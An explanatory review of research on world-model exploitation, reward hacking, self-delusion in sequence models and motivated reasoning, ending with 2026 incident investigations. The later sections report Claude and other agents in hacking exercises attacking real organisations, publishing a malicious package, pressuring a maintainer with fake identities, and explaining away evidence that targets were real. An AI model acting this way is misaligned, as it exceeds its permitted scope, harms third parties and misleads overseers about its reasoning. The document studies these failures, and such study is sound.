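Lambert and colleagues found a similar gap in learned models. When they trained a model of the cart and pole only on data from a controller's own runs, it predicted the controller's usual situations well, but its error over the full range of positions and speeds soon grew. According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), this is often acceptable for an agent with a single, unchanging task. It becomes a problem when the environment changes. If somebody locks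 the lobby, the robot will have to plan with the part of its model it has neglected.

Penalties for uncertainty can make the gap worse. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservatism*, study agents that use a world model to learn to imitate an expert. A cautious agent avoids situations where its model's predictions are uncertain, so it never collects the data that would make them more certain. But a slip or a push can still put it in one of those situations.

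Their remedy is to train two policies. The main policy performs the task and pays a penalty for uncertainty U. The explorer only collects data, and earns a bonus for uncertainty in places from which the main policy could recover:

main policy's reward = D − 10U

explorer's reward = D + 10UG.

D measures how closely the behaviour resembles the expert's, and G, between 0 and 1, measures how well the main policy could get back to such behaviour from where the explorer ends up. In a training run of 500 steps, the explorer acts for 150 steps in short bursts. After training, the designers deploy only the main policy. In tests of walking, navigation and handling objects, the researchers report better imitation and more robust behaviour with the same amount of real experience.

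The factor G keeps the explorer from studying things unrelated to the task. But the agent calculates G by simulating the main policy in the same world model whose gaps the explorer is meant to fill. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot can climb back up a staircase, the explorer has a reason to go down it.

### When an action counts as evidence

Some models predict the agent's actions as well as the world. A sequence model, such as a language model, learns to continue recorded sequences, which may contain both what an expert did and what happened next. Engineers can then use it as an agent by having it take whichever action it predicts the expert would take next. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show that such a model can take its own guesses as evidence that they are correct.

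In their smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that someone opens. If the model watches the expert open box 1, it can infer where the prize is:

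P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

This is correct, because the expert would open box 1 only if the prize were there. When the model chooses instead, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks box 1 with a probability of one half. If it then adds this choice to its history and treats it like any other recorded action, the same calculation gives a probability of one that the prize is in box 1, although the real chance is still one half. If the model had picked box 2, the calculation would have put the prize there with equal certainty.

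The mistake is to reason from the choice back to the knowledge behind it, when there was no knowledge behind it. Ortega and colleagues correct this by treating the model's own action as an intervention, written do(a). An intervention can affect what happens later but is not evidence about what came before. The model's belief about the boxes therefore stays as it was:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = ½.

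The predicted chance of a prize is then 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½, which is correct. Once the box is open, the model learns from its contents as usual.

The correction requires knowing what causes what. If a host put the prize in whichever box the model had picked, the model would be right to predict that the prize was in that box.

#### A guess that grows stronger as it fails

Ortega and colleagues tested whether disappointing results would correct the delusion, using five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. Their imperfect expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

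Suppose the model initially gives each machine a 20% chance of being the best, then plays machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own choice as the expert's, the choice favours machine 3 over any other machine by six to one, because the expert plays the best machine six times as often as any other. The loss counts against machine 3 by only three to one, so the combined evidence favours it by two to one and its probability of being the best rises to 33%. After three plays of machine 3 without a win, the probability reaches 67%. If the model instead treats its choice as an intervention, only the loss counts as evidence, and the probability falls to about 8% after one play.

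In the published runs, machine 1 was the best, but one model that treated its actions as evidence played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only 5 times. Another such model played mostly machine 2, and a third happened to settle on machine 1. All three models that treated their actions as interventions tried several machines and were mostly playing machine 1 by the end.

This error differs from motivated reasoning because no preference for reward drives it. The model would be as likely to confirm a harmful guess as a beneficial one. AIXI avoids the problem because its programs take the agent's actions as inputs rather than predicting them, and Ortega and colleagues note that ordinary reinforcement learning avoids it for a similar reason.

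Language models are more exposed, because their own words and other people's words enter the same text. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that tells a customer the menu is cheeseburgers. When the customer corrects it, it agrees that the menu is tacos, but when asked again it goes back to cheeseburgers. Their evidence comes from the slot machines, not from a trained language model. They also expect the difference to be small when the text makes clear what the writer knew, for example by including the menu. But if developers add a model's output to the data for its next round of training, the new model will learn the old one's guesses as though an informed person had written them.

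Training can teach a sequence model to treat its actions correctly. The model chooses an action and continues from the result, but the training program scores it on the probability it gave to the action an expert would have taken at that point. This requires an expert who can respond to situations the model creates. In general, recordings alone are not enough, however many there are. If the model opens box 1 where the recorded expert opened box 2, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Engineers can't substitute another recording in which the expert opened box 1, because in that recording the prize was in box 1.

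## How is exploiting a world model related to reward hacking?

When the cleaning robot parks in one spotless corner, the rule for awarding points is wrong, though its map of the office is right. When it plans a route through a partition, the fault is in the map instead. Either way, it prefers a plan that is worse than another it could have chosen. Two papers, from 2022 and 2026, turn this resemblance into a pair of matching definitions, and the later one works out how far the resemblance holds.

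### Two matching definitions

Both definitions use the value of a policy, J(π), which is the total reward that policy π earns on average, with later rewards discounted. Calculating it requires a reward function, which gives the reward for each action in each state, and a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state. Changing either can change which policies have higher values.

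*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* keeps the transition model fixed and compares two reward functions. They are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J<sub>1</sub>(π) < J<sub>1</sub>(π′) and J<sub>2</sub>(π) > J<sub>2</sub>(π′).

Usually one function is the reward the designers wrote, and the other measures their true objective. The two functions are unhackable on a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another never raises the agent's score on one function while lowering its score on the other.

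The paper's example is a robot that chooses which rooms of a house to clean. Suppose cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen is worth 1 each. If the designers reward the attic and the bedroom but forget the kitchen, they are safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on their reward but lower on the true one. If they reward only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic (1 point) to cleaning the other two rooms (0 points), although the other two are worth twice as much. Roughly, designers can leave things out as long as everything they omit matters less, combined, than any single thing they include.

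*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* keeps the reward function fixed and compares two transition models, T and T′. They are exploitable if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J<sub>T</sub>(π) > J<sub>T</sub>(π′) and J<sub>T′</sub>(π′) > J<sub>T′</sub>(π).

Here T can be the real office and T′ the robot's map of it.

### Two routes through the office

Suppose the robot can work its way along the corridor or take a shortcut, which the builders have closed with a partition.

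| | Corridor | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Reward according to the robot's map | 70 | 90 |
| Reward in the real office | 70 | 40 |

The shortcut ranks first on the map and last in the real office, so the two are exploitable. The same numbers can describe reward hacking. Suppose there is no partition, but the shortcut crosses a polished floor that looks clean in photographs whether or not the robot has brushed it. The robot then actually receives 90 points for the shortcut, while the inspector with the white cloth gives it 40.

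Both definitions depend on how policies are ranked, not on how accurate the estimates are. Suppose the partition has a door, and the shortcut brings 90 points when the door is open and 40 when it is shut. If the door is open with probability p, the shortcut is worth 40 + 50p points on average, which is more than the corridor's 70 when p is above 0.6. A robot that believes p is 0.5 when the door never opens has a bad map, but it still correctly chooses the corridor. If the robot instead believes p is 0.61 when it is really 0.59, its map is excellent, but it wrongly chooses the shortcut and gets half a point less on average.

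### Why large sets of policies always contain a conflict

The 2022 paper proves that hackable pairs of reward functions are almost impossible to avoid on large sets of policies, and the 2026 paper proves the same for exploitable pairs of models. Both theorems exclude pairs in which either member is trivial, because it gives every policy the same value, and pairs that are equivalent, because both members rank all policies in the same order. Every other pair is hackable or exploitable if the set of policies contains an open set, which is to say some policy together with every policy close enough to it. The set of all policies meets this condition if the agent may choose its actions at random.

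Randomness matters because it creates policies that lie between the obvious ones. Suppose the robot can also go through the lobby, which always earns 60 points. The door is open one day in ten, but the robot believes it is open three days in ten.

| | Corridor | Lobby | Shortcut | Corridor or shortcut, by coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| According to the robot's map | 70 | 60 | 55 | 62.5 |
| In the real office | 70 | 60 | 45 | 57.5 |

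The map ranks the three routes in the right order, but it also ranks the coin toss above the lobby, even though the coin toss is worse in the real office.

The 2022 paper gives a general argument for reward functions that explains why something like this has to happen. Two rankings that never conflict agree on a best and a worst policy, here the corridor and the shortcut. By mixing these in different shares, the robot can obtain any value in between. In the real office, the mixture is worth as much as the lobby when the robot takes the corridor 60% of the time, but according to its map a third of the time is enough. At any share between those two figures, the mixture looks better than the lobby but is worse. A conflict can be avoided only if the two shares are equal for every policy, which makes the rankings identical.

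This argument works for policies that can toss a coin once at the start and stick to the result. It doesn't cover policies that choose afresh at every step using only the current state, because tossing a coin at every step isn't equivalent to tossing one at the start. For those policies, the 2022 proof relies on value being a sum of rewards, weighted by how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Changing the reward function doesn't affect these weights, but changing the transition model does, so the proof doesn't apply to transition models.

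The 2026 paper therefore compares gradients. At any policy, the gradient of J is the direction in which a small change to the action probabilities raises the value fastest. Suppose the robot takes a little probability from the lobby and splits it equally between the corridor and the shortcut. For each percentage point added to each route, the value rises by 0.05 according to the map and falls by 0.05 in the real office. Whenever the two models' gradients point in different directions, some change like this raises the value in one model and lowers it in the other. Taking a small step from the original policy in that direction, and another in the opposite direction, gives two policies that the models rank in opposite order.

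The remaining possibility is that the gradients point the same way at every policy in the open set. The value of a policy is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so this agreement on the open set extends to all policies. The models are then equivalent, which the theorem excludes. Since the proof uses only values, it also covers reward functions and gives the 2022 theorem as a special case.

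Restricting the agent to policies whose value is within a fixed distance of the best doesn't help, because that set of policies also contains an open set. The same is true of policies that are nearly but not completely deterministic. The theorems assume that there are finitely many states and at least two but finitely many actions, that every state is reachable, and that the agent can see which state it is in.

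### When the agent has only a few policies

The 2022 paper has a more positive result for finite sets of policies, such as the set of policies that never act at random. For any reward function, there is another that is unhackable with respect to it and is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. It can be found by gradually changing the original function into its opposite. Every strict preference between two policies has to reverse along the way, and it must become a tie before it reverses. The process stops at the first tie, where the new function no longer distinguishes those two policies but hasn't reversed any preference.

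The 2026 paper found a gap in this result. With only two policies, for example, a second reward function can rank them the same way, tie them or reverse them, and the theorem guarantees none of these outcomes. The theorem requires that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on a single line, a condition that is easy to satisfy in practice.

Even with this correction, the guarantee fails for transition models. Suppose an office has carpet and tiles, and a robot earns a point whenever it vacuums carpet or mops tiles. The robot is equally likely to start on either floor, and it has three possible policies: always use the right tool, always use the wrong tool, or always vacuum. Using the right tool earns a point at every step, and using the wrong one never does. Always vacuuming earns an amount in between, whatever the robot believes about which floor comes next. All transition models therefore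 rank the three policies in the same order, so no second, non-equivalent model exists.

The example shows that a usefully simplified model does not always exist for a finite set of policies. The paper takes it as a sign that exploitation persists even in finite sets, but exploitation is impossible here because no map could mislead this robot about its three policies. Other finite sets do allow a useful simplification. If the robot choosing among three routes believed the door was open four days in ten, it would lose the distinction between the shortcut and the lobby, valuing them equally, but would not reverse the ranking of any two routes. The paper leaves open which tasks and finite sets allow such a simplification.

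### Turning one failure into the other

The 2026 paper also proves that any case of exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking. The proof starts with two policies that the map ranks in the wrong order. It keeps the real office but defines a new reward function, in which the reward for each action is how much more often the worse policy takes it than the better one. If choosing a route is the robot's only action, the new reward is +1 for the shortcut and −1 for the corridor. The shortcut scores higher under the new reward and the corridor scores higher under the original, so the two reward functions are hackable. In general, the worse policy outscores the better one under the new reward by the squared distance between their visit counts, which is always positive.

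This establishes only a rather weak link. The construction uses the map only to pick the two policies, and it would work equally well for any two policies with different values. The link does mean that someone who sees the robot choose the shortcut can't tell from that choice alone whether its map or its reward is at fault, but a remedy for reward hacking won't necessarily repair a map.

The reverse translation isn't always possible. Suppose a robot earns a point each time it beeps and nothing when it flashes a light, while its designers wanted the opposite. The two rewards rank "always beep" and "always flash" in opposite order, so they are hackable. An error in a transition model can only make an agent wrong about the consequences of its actions. No such error could have caused this mistake, because both rewards depend only on the action, not on where the robot ends up.

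### A horizon within which exploitation stays small

Since large sets of policies always contain conflicts, the 2026 paper asks when the conflicts are small. It calls two models ε-exploitable if they disagree about a pair of policies and each prefers its own favourite by more than ε. Let δ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities the two models give to the same outcome. With rewards between 0 and 1, the models are not ε-exploitable if the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

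H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

A discount factor γ of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10 steps, and one of 0.99 gives 100. For ε = 1, which is the most the agent can earn in one step, the formula gives these limits:

| Largest error in the model (δ) | Safe horizon in steps |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 101 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 4% | 6 |
| 100% | 2 |

To plan about ten times as far, the agent needs a model with about a hundredth of the error.

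The proof uses a bound from Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, on the error in a model's estimate of a single policy's value. An older bound effectively counts a further share δ of the probability as misplaced at every step, even once the total exceeds 100%. With a horizon of 100 steps and δ = 2%, the older bound is 198, although the agent can't earn more than 100. Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the model still places correctly, which is at least (1 − δ)<sup>t</sup> after t steps. Their bound in the same case is about 66. If two models are ε-exploitable, the value of at least one of the two policies must differ by more than ε between the models. The models therefore can't be ε-exploitable if the horizon is short enough to keep every such difference within ε.

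The limit can't be improved without further assumptions. Suppose a robot earns a point at every step until it falls down a staircase, and one of two routes carries a 1% risk of falling at each step. If the robot's map swaps the two routes, then at a horizon of 11 steps it expects 11 points from the dangerous route and 10 from the safe one, when the reverse is true. At a horizon of 100 steps, the same error makes a difference of about 50 points.

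This guarantee is least useful where exploitation is most likely, because it depends on the model's largest error anywhere. Designers of a learned model usually can't measure that error. If a map shows an open passage where there is a partition, its error at that spot is 100%, however accurate it is elsewhere, and the guarantee then covers only two steps.

### What "unavoidable" leaves open

The theorems prove that a conflicting pair of policies exists. They don't show that the agent will find the pair, that the loss will be large, or that the pair includes the agent's preferred policy. The robot with three routes has an exploitable map but still takes the corridor, which really is best. Conflicts among nearly optimal policies can also be tiny. For example, taking the corridor 98% of the time and the lobby otherwise is worth 69.8 points. Taking the corridor 99% of the time and the shortcut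 otherwise is really worth 69.75, though the map predicts 69.85.

The size of a model's error is also a poor guide to the damage. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compared pairs of models in a small test with a horizon of 10 steps, using policies that differed in a single probability. One pair had a largest error of 0.81 and was exploitable only up to ε = 0.66, while another had a largest error of 0.64 but was exploitable up to ε = 4.35. The theoretical limit was above 8 for both pairs.

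The definitions are also symmetrical, so they include harmless conflicts. A policy with a low reward and very good results makes a reward function hackable, but an agent that maximises the reward is unlikely to find that policy. The 2022 paper notes that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process. The paper concludes that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

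Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose defining reward hacking by actual harm. Their definition requires the designers' reward to correlate with the true reward in the situations that a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, encounters. An agent that optimises the designers' reward is then reward hacking if it earns less true reward than the base policy. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars earn reward for the average speed of traffic, which normally goes with short journeys. The cars learn to block the slip roads so that motorway traffic flows freely, while the drivers behind them wait indefinitely. Measured by total commuting time, the true objective, the result was about 25 times worse than the base policy's. When the researchers penalised the cars for reaching situations that are rare under the base policy, the result was about twice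 as good as the base policy's.

This standard can be met. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the reward functions its method corrects are not hackable in this sense.

A similar test would work for world models, with the policy that collected the data as the base. The Doom controllers in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) would fail it at the lowest temperature, where they did slightly worse in the real game than the random agent that collected the data. At the best temperature they would pass easily, even though their model was still imperfect and therefore almost certainly exploitable under the 2026 definition.

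### What the agent's rewards can correct

The delusion box is a form of reward tampering, which is a kind of reward hacking, so it belongs on the reward hacking side of the comparison. The corrupted reward fills the role that the designers' badly chosen reward has in the 2022 definition. The table compares the robot that tapes over its lens with the one that takes the closed shortcut. True performance is the inspector's score, on a scale where an honest shift scores 70.

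| | Predicted reward | Received reward | True performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest cleaning | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Delusion box | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Model exploitation | 90 | 40 | 40 |

With the delusion box, the reward the robot predicts matches the reward it gets. Only the inspector's score is bad, and the robot never sees it. The robot therefore has no prediction error to learn from, and more experience only confirms that the tape works. The reward-maximiser in Ring and Orseau's box can still see the dirt, but this doesn't contradict any of its predictions.

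With model exploitation, the reward falls 50 points short of the prediction. A robot that learns from this shortfall will lower its estimate for the shortcut and return to the corridor. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) studies this self-correction in DreamerV3, an agent whose policy trains entirely inside its world model. When the agent collects its own data, it visits the places its current policy leads to, and the new data improve the model there. Further training can make the policy worse if the agent learns only from another agent's recordings.

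Robotics researchers now build this correction into training. *VLAW* (2026) reports that world models for robots tend to be too optimistic because most of their training data show successful demonstrations. Its method runs the policy on a real robot, labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and trains the world model on both. *Rollback* (2026) also keeps updating its world model with results from running the policy on real robots. On three tasks, its success rates were 11 to 12 percentage points above those of the best alternative, though other changes in the method may account for part of the gain.

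An agent that trains inside its model gets this correction later. *WoVR* (2026) describes long imagined runs in which errors build up until the model shows a success where the real attempt would have failed. The policy then receives a reward for the imagined success. During this stage, predicted and received rewards agree, as they do in the delusion box, and they differ only when the robot tries the task for real. *WoVR* reduces the problem much as short rollouts do, by starting some imagined runs close to the critical moments of a task, especially those where the current policy has failed.

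Experience can correct a model in this way only if the rewards are genuine. *VLAW* uses a vision-language model to judge success, and the researchers found that this judge wasn't accurate enough until they had trained it on labels from real attempts. If a judge accepts failures as successes, real attempts will seem to confirm the world model's overly optimistic predictions. The cleaning robot could have both a wrong map and a false reward. With tape over its lens, it would collect 100 points for a shift spent pushing against the partition, and its rewards would never show that the map was wrong.

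## Do language-model agents read evidence in the way that suits their task?

An agent whose observations and rewards are genuine can still keep a convenient false belief by explaining away the evidence against it, as the cleaning robot did when it took a dark patch for a shadow. An observer could only guess from the robot's next action how it had interpreted the patch. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Researchers can read in it how a model interprets the evidence, although the chain of thought may leave out what actually determined the answer.

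### A habit that conflicts with an instruction

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) produced motivated reasoning by training a model to do one thing and then instructing it to do the opposite. They used Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, in five settings. In one, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In the other four, the model advised on a choice between a safe option and a gamble, or between a smaller payment now and a larger one later, and they rewarded it for always recommending the same kind of option.

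The model wrote 16 responses to each training question. Training then made responses like the highest-scoring one more likely and those like the lowest-scoring one less likely. After ten rounds, the models usually earned the maximum reward.

The researchers then tested the models with a "constitution", a list of principles that opposed the trained habit. As training went on, the models in all five settings followed these principles less, though their reasoning still referred to them. One model, whose principles called for the greatest long-term benefit, recommended the immediate payment. It cited the principle of helpfulness and played down the larger sum, writing "I may not even need it in a year". Another concluded that writing a racist essay would benefit society because it would make people angry enough to fight racism.

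A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and the average score rose steadily over training. One of the researchers also rated 50 examples by hand. These ratings were identical to the model's in 27 cases and within one point in 46.

The most convincing evidence is that the effect works in both directions. Models trained to prefer gambles found reasons to gamble when the principles called for caution, and models trained to be cautious did the reverse. The reward therefore determined the direction of the bias. Changing the reward would expose a biased cleaning robot in the same way.

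The scores are less reliable. The judge could see the principles, so it may have marked some reasoning down just for reaching a conclusion they forbid. The main test also asked the model for its preferred answer before it worked through the principles, which encouraged it to defend that answer. When Howe and Carroll instead told the model to follow the principles directly, it did so more often, but in most settings it still followed them less as training went on. They used only one small model and ran each experiment once.

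Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, in which the text misreports how the model reached its answer. A chain of thought can accurately record a biased process, and it can also mislead a reader. A small monitoring model often correctly flagged an answer as breaking the principles when given the answer alone, then approved the same answer when also given the reasoning. Such cases became more common over training. The larger Gemini model made this mistake on at most 2 of about 60 test examples.

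### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for motivated reasoning in a model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They gave three small open models multiple-choice questions, each with and without a hint pointing to one answer. The hint might be a claim that an expert favoured that answer, or an earlier reply, attributed to the model, that gave it.

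If the hint made the model switch to the suggested answer, the researchers labelled its reasoning "motivated". If the model gave the suggested answer with or without the hint, they labelled it "aligned". They kept only cases where the reasoning didn't mention the hint, so the two kinds can be hard to tell apart from the text.

They then trained probes, small predictors that take activations as input. Probes applied after the reasoning separated the two kinds better than GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, could from the full text. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning did about as well as GPT-5 nano, so the activations often indicated in advance where the reasoning would end. In a harder test that included cases where the model resisted the hint, these early probes ranked a motivated case above an unmotivated one 65–82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

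A different probe predicted which answer the hint had suggested. In one example, its accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, close to the chance level of 25% in the middle, and 95% near the end. The model seems to return to the hint as it reaches an answer.

"Motivated" has a weaker meaning here than in Howe and Carroll's experiment. Nobody rewarded these models for following the hints, and an expert's opinion can be a good reason to change an answer. The fault is that the model presents the answer as though it had worked it out from the question alone. Mirtaheri and Belkin don't know whether the features their probes detect cause the behaviour, or whether the method works beyond multiple-choice questions with explicit hints.

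### Exercises that reached the real internet

More serious cases emerged in 2026, involving agents on much longer tasks. Developers often test a model's hacking ability with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden data, the flag. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during such exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August.

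In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model then accessed a real security company's database. An internal research model broke into another company's system after its practice target shut down. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as the fictional one in its exercise. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, tried eight times to give up using a command that didn't work, and then attacked an outside system.

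Anthropic's July explanation was that the misconfiguration had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. This would make the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew this explanation in September. Anthropic now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. It attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, its term for motivated reasoning, and to recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

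### The same evidence in and out of context

Early in the run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems around it gave the year as 2026, although real systems would have done the same. After automated security scanners installed its package, it described them as part of a realistic simulation.

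Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the output of each of the model's actions, one at a time, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the run, the model had clearly labelled the output as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It had attributed the output to the simulation in 72% and ignored the question in the other 27%.

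These figures are not quite comparable because the copies answered a direct question, whereas the original model commented unprompted and only on some actions. But it still settled on "simulated" for more than 98% of the actions where it took a position. The copies also lacked the information that there was no internet access, which was a legitimate reason to expect a simulation. Part of the gap would therefore appear even if the original model had read the evidence without bias.

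The internal research model allows a fairer comparison, because it deliberated at length about whether its surroundings were real and ran tests to check. It labelled 31% of the evidence from this period as real, 38% as simulated and 24% as ambiguous, and took no position on the rest. Fresh copies of the model judged 66% of the same evidence to be real. Some of the evidence was confusing, since a few replies arrived too fast for a distant server. Still, the model concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet, and did so again in 75% of replays. When researchers later suggested to the model that its reading had been biased, it at least partly agreed every time.

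Anthropic also paused Mythos 5's transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of answers. By action 250 the figure was about 15%, and it was near zero when the model published the package at around action 1,400. It then rose to about 40% after a compaction, in which a summary replaces the older part of a long transcript. The evidence hadn't changed at that moment, so the answers must have depended partly on what else was in the model's context.

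Two further results suggest that something other than the evidence influenced the model's answers. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when researchers described the question as a private note that its operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise. When it conceded some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it went back to expressing certainty in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less.

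### Editing the transcript

Anthropic tested how the evidence affected the model's actions by editing the transcript and rerunning the model from the edited point. When the researchers added signs of a real internet just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of runs in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without these signs. When they edited the transcript at an earlier point, it did so in 74% to 89% of runs, whatever they added.

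Mythos 5 did stop pursuing its original way of publishing the package in every run where the researchers inserted an unambiguous statement that the other computer was live on the public internet and not a replica. In 22% of these runs, though, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

The researchers also tried a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. It worked very well when it was the last thing the model read, but its effect soon faded.

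| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Runs in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect because a few turns of the model's own activity were enough to override the instruction. It found the same pattern in the internal research model and Opus 4.7.

Those two models differed from Mythos 5 in other ways. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the organisers had arranged access. It therefore acted against the company's system in about two-thirds of runs, whether or not it saw a record showing that the business was years old. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23% of runs, where the model mostly did harmless reading, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. When researchers asked who had given permission, the model admitted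 every time that it had none.

The internal research model stopped by itself once it recognised the name of a real company, and in July Anthropic took this as an encouraging sign. But when researchers replayed the transcript from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. When they wrote the first sentence of its reasoning for it, the model always stopped if that sentence stated that the target was real, and never if it stated that the target was simulated. With a neutral sentence, it stopped in 14% of runs.

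### Signs of doubt inside the model

If Mythos 5 internally represented its surroundings as real while calling them simulated, its activations might show this. Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into short, plain-language descriptions. In 44 of the 234 cases (19%) where the model called its environment simulated, the tool's description indicated that something was real. A second tool showed that activations associated with words such as "probably" were slightly more common when the model called its surroundings simulated, at 11.6% of positions in the text compared with 8.2% in similar passages.

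In about 4% of the answers in which Mythos 5 denied doing any harm, the first tool repeatedly produced descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". The model was writing an argument for continuing at that moment, so the phrase may just describe the text. The tool can also produce false descriptions. A network can represent that a payment page looks real without representing that it is real. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive by themselves.

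### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic then tested its models in 12 simulated scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, scoring each run from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4. Most older models did worse, averaging about 4.5 to 5.9, while two newer ones, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, averaged below 2. By this measure Mythos 5 was not unusually biased for its time, although it was by far the most willing to take harmful actions in a simulated version of the exercise.

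Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2–4% of training episodes across several models. Most often, a model argued that breaking a rule was acceptable because the tests wouldn't check for it. The rate didn't rise during training, so Anthropic concludes that training doesn't directly encourage the behaviour. A count of training episodes could miss the bias Howe and Carroll found, though, because it appeared when their models received conflicting instructions after training. But Mythos 5's average in the 12 scenarios fell from 5.2 midway through this stage of training to 4.1 at the end, so on that measure the problem didn't get worse in the second half of the stage.

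Researchers found the excuse that "this is only a simulation" in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes. In one, the model justified paying for a ticket with a colleague's card on the grounds that it was in a sandbox, which was true. Anthropic suggests that models trained mostly in simulations may assume they are in another one whenever they are unsure.

The clearest result comes from a set of early training tasks that could not be completed legitimately and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, and released the one without, which employees found more usable. When researchers later resumed training from the midpoint with a broader set of such tasks, the average score fell to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake, though it has not found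 a single root cause.

### The British case

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had a similar incident in July. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a capture-the-flag exercise. In ten of them, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took part in 43 runs and was responsible in nine of the ten. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

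AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, so a faulty connection does not explain the model's mistake. AISI initially reached no conclusion about how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario. It published a fuller investigation on 23 October, the same day Anthropic published its own.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary that Mythos 5 would have received after a compaction. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, as though the model had learned them earlier, then let it continue in a simulation. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section headed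 "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Five other models, two of them from OpenAI, also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this discrepancy depended on the question researchers asked. When they asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear discrepancy.

Järviniemi and colleagues also compiled 15 types of argument that they considered plainly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Mythos 5 used invalid arguments more often than any other model compared, including less capable ones. All the invalid arguments the researchers observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

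This one-sidedness is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than they suggest. The maintainer really was human, so every model that got the answer wrong had to err in the same direction. An unbiased but careless reasoner would also have made most of its bad arguments for the wrong answer.

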